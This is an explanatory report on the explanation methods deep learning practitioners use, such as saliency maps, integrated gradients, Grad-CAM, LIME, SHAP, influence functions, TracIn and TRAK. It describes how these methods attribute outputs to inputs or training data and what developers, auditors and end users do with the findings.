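# Which model explanation methods deep learning practitioners use, and why

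## The two kinds of insight and who uses them

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers it acquires in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so its developers cannot find the cause of a wrong answer by reading the code. An explanation method is a procedure for explaining why a trained network behaves as it does. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) dates the first research on such methods to the late 1980s. Researchers have since proposed a great many. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77 per cent proposed a new method.

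Explanation methods give two kinds of insight. One traces an output to data, either parts of the input or training examples. The other describes the network itself, either its design or its learned parameters.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations vary with the input.

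A network's architecture is the number of layers (the depth), the number of neurons in each layer (the width), and how the neurons connect. A tuning guide from Google gives the example of three hidden layers with 10, 5 and 3 neurons. A model is an architecture together with a value for every weight. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, there are 50 weights between the first two hidden layers in the example. Working networks have millions or billions of weights. Most layers in image networks are convolutional, meaning their neurons act as small filters that slide across the picture. The size of the filter is also part of the architecture.

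Training sets the weights. The developer supplies training data, which for an image classifier means correctly labeled pictures. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Hyperparameters are the settings the developer picks for this process, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment) and the number of epochs (complete passes through the data). Many writers also call depth and width hyperparameters, but it is clearer to treat them as part of the architecture because they describe the network's design.

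A developer who sees a fault in a model can change the data, hyperparameters or architecture and retrain it. Weights are harder to change directly. Researchers have techniques for editing them, but weights usually change only when something that shapes training changes. Activations depend on the weights and the input, so they can help diagnose a fault but are rarely what needs repair.

Developers use some of these options more often than others. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (Islam, Pan and colleagues, 2020) sorts 667 bug fixes from Stack Overflow and GitHub into fifteen patterns. Overhauling the architecture, which the paper describes as generally the step developers take when other changes have failed, accounts for about 5 per cent of the fixes. Developers changed the size of a layer more often, but typically to make it fit the layers next to it. Many of these bugs stopped a program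 from running, so the figures are weak evidence of how developers fix networks that run but give wrong answers. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) includes such faults, and its largest category is training, which covers both data quality and hyperparameters. One person interviewed for that paper had seen accuracy shift by up to 10 or 15 per cent after changing the learning rate by one or two orders of magnitude.

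Part of the reason is that changing a model's design can take more work than adding photographs. Adding photographs means training again, but usually with the same design and roughly the same settings. A new design may require retuning all the settings, and Google warns that changing the batch size alone typically means starting the tuning over. Google also advises developers to begin by reproducing a documented model for a similar problem, so developers who follow this advice work with an architecture that somebody else chose.

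### One classifier, three findings

For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who build image classifiers, using an invented case. In it, a company wants to help blind people make sense of the rooms they are in. An intern has collected photographs from the Web and used them to retrain a ResNet, a standard image network already trained on a large general collection of pictures. The resulting model sorts photographs into bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms, but it confuses kitchens with dining rooms.

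A data-level insight is a finding about inputs or training examples. In the case's sample photographs, the only kitchen that the network labels a dining room is also the only one with stools. A developer could investigate this clue with two kinds of method. Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, and for an image the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. Training-data attribution scores each training example by its contribution instead. If the saliency map highlighted the stools, and the most influential training examples were dining rooms full of similar seats, the developer would suspect a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. How reliable this suspicion is depends on the method's faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches what the network computes. To address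 the suspected problem, the developer could add pictures of kitchens with stools to the training data and train the network again.

An architecture-level insight is a finding about the design, for example that the classifier has more layers than it can use. A neuron in an early layer receives information from only a small patch of the image, its receptive field, and this patch grows from layer to layer. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, argued that once the patch exceeds the whole image, further layers have nothing new to combine. They tested this on four networks of 11 to 19 layers with images 32 pixels wide. They fitted a linear probe to each layer, a simple classifier trained on that layer's activations, to see how much of the task the network had solved by that point. Probe accuracy rose until the layer they had predicted, then stopped rising. Developers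 can delete the layers after that point, and *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) reports that doing so has reduced computation without lowering accuracy.

Suppose the probes showed that the last layers of the room classifier were idle. (The calculation alone could not establish this, because a ResNet has connections that bypass layers, and Richter and colleagues found that these let later layers keep improving the result.) The developer could remove the idle layers and retrain, and the network would run faster on a phone, but it would probably still classify kitchens with stools as dining rooms. Having too many layers is a structural bug, a fault in the model's design, with no known link to the error the developer was investigating.

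The opposite fault, too few layers, might well cause the confusion, but this is harder to establish. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepEyes, a tool that helps developers find patterns the network fails to detect. Such patterns indicate that the network may need more filters or layers, but developers still have to find out by trial and error how many to add and where.

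A weight-level insight concerns the learned weights or the activations they produce. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network much like the room classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It was trained only on scene labels, but individual neurons came to respond to airplanes, trees or people's heads. The researchers silenced four of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by forcing their output to zero. These neurons responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and without them accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With the twenty neurons most important for this task silenced, it fell to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs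 via Ablation* (2018) reports a similar result for a neuron whose removal raises the error rate on bedrooms but has a negligible effect on other categories.

The room classifier might likewise have a neuron that responds to seats around a flat surface, and silencing it might make the classifier label the misread kitchen correctly. This would be a causal finding, and a more precise one than a heatmap. But silencing the neuron permanently would make the classifier worse at recognizing real dining rooms, so the developer would need another way to fix the error. One technique that Balayn and colleagues cite identifies the neurons responsible for certain errors and then gathers training samples meant to correct them, so the repair is again made through the data.

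### Sorting methods by their findings

An explanation method can use a network's internals and still give insight into the data rather than the network. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a popular method that computes how sensitive the score for a class is to the activations of the last convolutional layer. It combines the results into a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in some standard networks. The heatmap shows the developer which region of the photograph contains the evidence for a class such as "dining room", so Grad-CAM is a data-level method.

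A method's technique is no better a guide to the kind of insight it gives. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that attribute an output to input features, to training examples and to internal components, and finds the same few techniques in all three. A researcher can grey out a patch of an image, leave one photograph out of the training set and retrain, or disable a neuron. Each time, the researcher measures how the output changes, and the finding is about the thing removed. The paper lists Grad-CAM with the methods for input features, which agrees with this report's sorting.

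Some methods can give either kind of finding. A linear probe gives a weight-level finding when it shows that the activations of the fifth layer already separate kitchens from dining rooms, and an architecture-level finding when a row of probes shows that the last layers add nothing. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, gives weight-level findings, since each entry describes something in the activations. Other classifications exist, such as the one in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025), which divides methods into behavioural and mechanistic ones and counts probes as behavioural. Sorting by finding is more useful for studying what people do with explanations, because a developer who learns something about stools has different work to do from one who learns something about the network's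 depth.

### Developers, auditors and end users

A practitioner is someone who builds, tests or maintains deep learning models as part of their work. Studies of practitioners include different groups of people, so a finding from one study may not apply to the people in another. The 18 people whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed all worked in industry or in public organisations such as hospitals. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, mostly data scientists and engineers but also a medical doctor and a design manager. The roughly fifty people interviewed by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* included professors who had consulted for companies. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners together.

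Developers want to know what to change, but their needs differ. Ras and colleagues distinguish engineers from application developers. Engineers extend the field and want to know how design choices and settings affect performance. Application developers often take a ready-made network, retrain it and build it into a product. Architecture-level insights are mainly for engineers, while most of the work on the room classifier is the kind application developers do.

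Auditors check a model against a standard, and they need not be machine learning experts. At the financial firms Bhatt and colleagues describe, internal risk and legal teams review every model before deployment. The firms want to test whether small changes to an input produce suspiciously large changes in the output. An auditor of the room classifier might ask whether it works as well in homes unlike those in the training photographs, since people in different cultures have different ideas of what a kitchen looks like. That auditor needs to know how the model behaves across many homes and has little use for the number of layers.

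The end user only needs to know whether to believe the label "dining room" this time. A blind user can't see a heatmap and would get more help from a short spoken warning that the room might also be a kitchen. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise advises researchers that different audiences may need different language and levels of abstraction to act on a finding.

Dhar and colleagues match methods to groups. They assign sparse autoencoders only to developers, and counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output, to everyone except developers. This is a design proposal, not a record of what people use. Hong and colleagues also found that the roles overlap, since one person may both build a model and help check it.

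### What each kind of study can show

Evidence about practice comes from four kinds of study. Interviews bring out practitioners' reasons, and Hong and colleagues chose them over watching people at work because they could reach more companies that way. But interviewees describe what they remember doing or expect to do, and researchers often recruit them through their own contacts. Surveys can measure how common a habit is if enough people answer. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had 34 respondents, so each person accounts for about three percentage points, and the researchers caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misread, so neither interviews nor surveys can establish that a method helps. Controlled experiments can, because researchers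 plant the fault themselves and compare people with and without the explanation. But the task is artificial, often with a small model and little time. Case reports give the most direct evidence that a finding led to a repair, because they describe changes people made to real models. However, engineers seldom write up unsuccessful analyses, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether a simpler check would have led to the same repair.

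## How attributions to inputs and training data work

For one output of a trained model, input attribution scores each part of the input, and training-data attribution scores each training example. Most of the methods compute these scores from gradients. A gradient lists how fast a number changes when each quantity it depends on changes a little. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works backward through the layers from the loss to find how the loss changes with every weight. The same procedure can find how the score for "dining room" changes with every pixel.

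### Gradients of the class score

The oldest of the common methods for deep networks is gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived from a simpler case. If a model's score for a class were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but near any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the class score $S_c$:

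$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. For a color image, $w$ has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. The map needs a single backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as one training step on one image. The developer must be able to compute the model's gradients, which rules out models available only through a web service. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) presents a library that applies gradient saliency and several related methods to a trained network in about five lines of code.

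Gradient maps of ordinary classifiers tend to look like scattered dots, so developers often smooth them, commonly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared these smoothed maps with the plain gradient maps of another network that was trained to ignore pixel noise. As more copies were averaged, the two sets of maps became up to 1.4 times more similar, although the networks themselves had not changed. A cleaner heatmap therefore doesn't necessarily represent the network more faithfully.

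The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a small network with one input, $x$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Something similar could happen in the previous section's room classifier, which mistakes a kitchen with stools for a dining room. If the stools have already raised the "dining room" score as high as they can, changing them slightly doesn't affect the score, so they don't show up in the map.

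Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a path instead of at one point. The developer chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

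$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which is the whole output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and the developer can check the approximation by comparing the total with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Each step requires its own gradient, so the method takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as gradient saliency. Both methods require the same access to the model.

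The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, any black pixel is identical to the baseline and scores exactly zero, so the map would not show a black stool even if the network relied on it heavily. A baseline of random noise also contains no objects, but it would give the stool's pixels nonzero scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, but both baselines can pass that check.

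The same team used integrated gradients on a network that reads a question about a table and predicts what kind of answer the question needs. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But the network had also learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A developer who sees this can add training questions that mention Charles but need other kinds of answers, or replace all names with a placeholder before training.

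### What an input attribution can reveal about architecture

Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the scores might otherwise carry information about things like architecture. The requirement is sensible if the aim is to explain a prediction, but it also means that integrated gradients cannot expose a redundant layer. If the last layers of the room classifier changed nothing, removing them would leave the network's function, and therefore its heatmaps, the same.

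Attributions can still reveal an architectural fault when it limits what the network can compute. Sundararajan and colleagues found one in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. The researchers found that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so every atom of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed the same amount. They needed to know the architecture to trace the identical scores to this fault.

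### Heatmaps from an inner layer

*Grad-CAM* uses gradients too, but stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a grid of activations called a feature map, $A^k$ for filter $k$. The method first gives each filter a weight, the gradient of the class score $y^c$ averaged over all $Z$ positions in the grid, and then adds up the feature maps using these weights:

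$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It requires a network with convolutional layers and access to the chosen layer's activations and gradients.

The user chooses which layer to use. Neurons in late layers respond to whole objects or parts of them, but their grid is coarse. If a late layer has a 14 by 14 grid and the input is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. That is enough to locate a stool, but not to tell whether its legs or its seat mattered. Earlier layers in such networks have finer grids, but *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps distinguish classes less well there.

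The paper also shows how heatmaps can lead to changes in the training data. The researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent in a further test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was judging by gender. The researchers then counted the men and women in the training images and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. The new model reached 90 per cent on a more balanced test set. Counting men and women at the start would have revealed the imbalance without a heatmap, but it was the heatmaps that prompted the researchers to count.

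### Changing the input and watching the output

The other two input methods need no gradients. Developers only change the input and record how the output changes, so they can use these methods on any model they can run, including one behind a web service.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For an image, LIME starts by dividing the picture into patches of similar pixels. It greys out a random selection of patches, runs the model on the result, and repeats this thousands of times. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the real model's output $f(z)$ from a list $z'$ of which patches were visible. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are close to the original $x$:

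$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ measures distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations that use many patches. Each patch's score is its coefficient in $g$. For text, the method deletes words instead of greying out patches.

The time an explanation takes depends on how fast the model runs. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from Inception, a large image network. Modern hardware is faster, but the method still needs thousands of model runs, while gradient saliency needs one.

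A developer using LIME must choose how to divide the image, what to put in place of a missing patch, how many samples to draw and how wide to make the neighbourhood. The resulting heatmap depends on these choices and partly on chance. Bansal and colleagues changed only the random seed and got a different heatmap for the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that enters when LIME samples the neighbourhood and fits its linear model. A developer can run LIME several times and distrust any patch that is highlighted in only some of the runs. Repetition does not help when patches are the wrong units for explaining the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", which no combination of present and absent patches could explain.

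When the features are words, the developer can remove the misleading ones. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older kind of model than a neural network, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94 per cent on posts it had not seen, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On separately collected web pages about the two subjects, the classifier scored only 57.3 per cent. The researchers then showed LIME explanations to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, who marked the words that should not matter. After three rounds of marking and retraining, each taking a worker less than four minutes, the classifiers used about 200 fewer words on average and did much better on the web pages.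 Removing stools from a set of photographs is harder, which is why findings about images more often lead to new pictures.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) makes similar changes to the input but replaces some of LIME's free choices with a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players who together earn the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output the model would be expected to give if it knew only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

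$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orderings. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only scoring method that satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average prediction. A missing feature must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

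The number of sets doubles with each feature, so 10 features mean 1,024 sets and 30 features mean more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples the sets and fits a linear model to the results. This is LIME's procedure with particular weights and no penalty. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already described LIME as an approximation to Shapley values with different weights. Lundberg and Lee also offer Deep SHAP, a faster version for neural networks that passes scores backward through the layers and so needs access to the model's internals.

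Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value. It usually takes values from other rows of the data, which assumes that the features are independent, and often they are not. With data on loan applicants, it may combine an age of 19 with thirty years of employment, and the model's output for this impossible person is then used to calculate the score. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about images.

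SHAP suits tables because columns are easy to name and drop. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patient ID correlated strongly with the answer the model had to predict. An attribution would rank patient ID among the most important features, and the developer would know to delete that column and retrain.

### One function, different scores

A function with two inputs is enough to show how the methods disagree. Take

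$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_1x_2$$

at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 5, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline, where it is 0. For LIME, the calculation uses all four combinations of present and absent features once each, a neighbourhood width of $\sigma = 1$ and no penalty.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
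| Shapley values | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| LIME | 4.19 | 2.19 | 6.39 |

The gradient is $2 + 3x_2$ for the first input and $3x_1$ for the second, which gives 5 and 3 at $(1,1)$. For integrated gradients, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the gradients are $2 + 3\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, which average 3.5 and 1.5. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 2 and $x_2$ then contributes 3. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes nothing and $x_1$ then contributes 5. The averages are again 3.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

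The disagreement comes from the term $3x_1x_2$, which depends on both inputs. The gradient counts it in full for each input, so its scores add up to 8 even though the output is 5. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs.

Each answer is correct for a different question. The gradient measures the effect of a small change: raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.05. The financial firms in the previous section wanted to test how sensitive their models were to such changes. The other two methods divide up the rise from 0 to 5, which is what someone needs to explain why one applicant's score is higher than a reference score. Neither 3.5 nor 1.5 is the amount the output would fall if a feature were removed. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by the full 5, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3. These figures match the gradient only because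 this function is a straight line in each input taken separately. A developer who plans to mask a feature should therefore measure the effect of masking it, then retrain the model and measure again, since a retrained model may use other features in its place.

The free choices change the scores even here. With $(1,0)$ as the baseline instead of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 3, so the less important input becomes the only important one. The model is the same, but the developer is now comparing the input with a case in which $x_1$ was already present. LIME's scores depend on the width of the neighbourhood, and are close to the gradient's 5 and 3 when it is very narrow and close to 3.5 and 1.5 when it is very wide.

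Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree either. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path and therefore determines the output. Shapley values assign one half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

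### Leaving out a training example

An input attribution can show that the room classifier reacts to stools, but not which photographs taught it to. The direct way to find out is to remove a photograph from the training data, train again, and see what changes. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, define the score of a training example $z$ for a test example $z'$ as

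$$\tau(z, z') = \mathcal{L}(z';\,\theta_{\setminus z}) - \mathcal{L}(z';\,\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the full model, and $\theta_{\setminus z}$ for those of the model trained without $z$. A positive score means that the loss goes up when the example is gone, so the example was helping.

Computing this leave-one-out score requires only the training data and the means to retrain the model, not access to its internals. But it takes one training run per example. CIFAR-10, a small standard image dataset, has 50,000 training examples, so at an hour per run, scoring them all would take more than five years on one machine. The scores would also be unreliable. Two runs on identical data usually end with slightly different weights because of random starting values and shuffling, and Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the effect of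 removing a single example from a modern network statistically insignificant.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the same quantity without retraining. Instead of removing an example, they consider giving it very slightly more weight in the training loss, and calculate how the best weights for the network would shift. Removing one of $n$ examples is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the leave-one-out score is approximately

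$$\tau(z, z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

These gradients are with respect to the weights, not the input. The right-hand gradient is the direction in which the training example pulls the weights, and the left-hand gradient measures how the loss on the test example changes when the weights move.

The influence formula places the inverse of the Hessian, $H$, between the two gradients. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. One example can hardly move the weights in a direction where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrains them, but it can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. Including the Hessian distinguishes a training example's influence from its resemblance to the test example. When Koh and Liang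 left it out in a test with handwritten digits, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a 7. When they included it, many of those images proved harmful.

The Hessian also makes the method computationally demanding, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and a single vector, so Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix. They approximate the product in many small steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. After that, each training example takes one more gradient and one multiplication. The developer needs the weights, the loss function and the complete labeled training set.

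The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights achieves it. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang add a small constant, called damping, to the Hessian to keep the calculation stable. They compared the predicted changes in loss with those from actual retraining and found a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not finished training. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 weights. With larger networks, researchers often apply the formula to the last layer alone and treat the earlier layers as fixed. The amount of damping and the choice of layers can also change which examples rank highest.

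The most direct use of attributions to training data is finding and fixing wrong labels. A mislabeled example tends to have a strong influence on its own loss, since no other example supports its label. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the emails used to train a spam filter, then ranked all the emails by how strongly each influenced its own loss. Reviewing the emails in that order would have repaired the data after fewer checks than starting with the emails the model got most wrong or picking at random.

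Influence scores can also show that data is missing. In another test, Koh and Liang predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Of the four left, three had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient, and a developer who saw that would know to collect more records of children. Koh and Liang had first tried examining the model's weights, since this simple model has one weight per input column, but this failed because 14 of the 127 columns had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

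Other results are harder to act on. When Koh and Liang looked up which training images had most helped a network recognize a certain fish, some of them were pictures of dogs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text, where a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction if that example were removed from the training data. A developer can delete or relabel an example based on its score, but the score does not show which words in the example had the effect.

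### Following the training run

Influence functions start from the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which instead goes back over the training run and adds up how much each training example changed the loss on a test example whenever it was used. When training takes a step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the weights move by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, and the loss on a test example $z'$ falls by approximately $\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z')\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from $z$ also reduces the loss on $z'$.

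In its ideal form the method would record this at every step, with one example per step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls that unrealistic, since training on single examples would be far too slow. TracIn therefore uses checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers commonly save during training anyway:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z';\theta_i)$$

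The method computes one gradient per training example per checkpoint and doesn't need to invert a Hessian. The developer needs the checkpoints as well as the training data, and someone who has downloaded only the finished model may not be able to get them. Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final weights alone can be noisy, because gradients become tiny once training has settled.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as the counterpart of integrated gradients for training examples. Integrated gradients splits the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input among the features. The ideal form of TracIn splits the fall in loss from the start to the end of training among the training examples. In both cases, the scores sum to the total change.

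The choice of checkpoints matters, much as the choice of baseline does. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 and searched for the wrong labels using checkpoints from different stages of training. They found more mislabeled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more mislabeled trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. When they combined several checkpoints, the first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and a third method. They applied all three methods only to the last layer, so influence functions may have performed worse than they would in a small model where the full calculation is possible.

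Garima and colleagues also ran TracIn on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs. The network mistook a microphone in one test picture for a band-aid. The training photographs that had most helped it learn about microphones showed a different style of microphone. The researchers suggested adding training pictures more like the misclassified one, but did not test whether this would work.

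Leave-one-out scores and TracIn can disagree when the training data contains duplicates. Suppose the intern who built the room classifier had downloaded the same picture of a dining room with stools twice. Removing either copy would change almost nothing because the other would remain, so both would have leave-one-out scores near zero. TracIn would credit both, since training used both. A developer deciding whether to delete one picture needs the leave-one-out score, while TracIn is better for finding the source of a model's behaviour. Neighbouring video frames or photographs from one furniture catalogue would raise the same problem. This is one reason to score groups of examples rather than single ones, and the developers whom Nguyen and colleagues consulted generally preferred group scores.

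*Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (Pfahler and Morik, 2022) presents a method that scores whole classes. Pfahler and Morik saved every weight update, not just occasional checkpoints, and trained on batches drawn from one class at a time. This let them show how much each class had contributed to the activations in any layer for a given image. The method requires a large archive and a changed training procedure, so a developer must decide to use it before training begins.

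### TRAK and the move to language models

*TRAK* (2023) returns to the formula for influence functions but makes the expensive part small. Near its final weights, a network behaves approximately like a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients. TRAK compresses each of these gradients, which has as many entries as the network has weights, into a short vector by multiplying it by a random matrix. Such a projection roughly preserves the angles between vectors, and the angles are what the scores depend on. If $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient of example $z$, $\Phi$ the table of these vectors for the whole training set, and $p(z)$ the probability the model gives to the correct label, the score for one trained model is

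$$\phi(z')^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi(z)\,\big(1 - p(z)\big)$$

The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian. Its size depends on the length of the short vectors, not on the number of weights, so a computer can invert it directly. The last factor reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right with confidence. TRAK averages over several separately trained models to reduce the effect of chance, but training them takes more compute. The developer chooses the number of models and the length of the vectors. Longer vectors lose less information but take more memory.

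TRAK's inventors applied it to image classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and CLIP, which matches images with text. They say it works only if the model is differentiable, as neural networks are, and the linear approximation holds, which they expect but cannot guarantee for larger models.

Compression matters for language models because their gradients are so large. In a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes up about 4 gigabytes at ordinary precision, so gradients for a million training documents would fill 4 petabytes. Compressed to 4,096 numbers each, they fit into about 16 gigabytes. The developer still has to compute every gradient once, and large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so scoring all of that text would take roughly as much computation as training the model did. Scoring the smaller set of examples used for fine-tuning, or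 a sample of documents picked out by a simpler search, takes much less computation.

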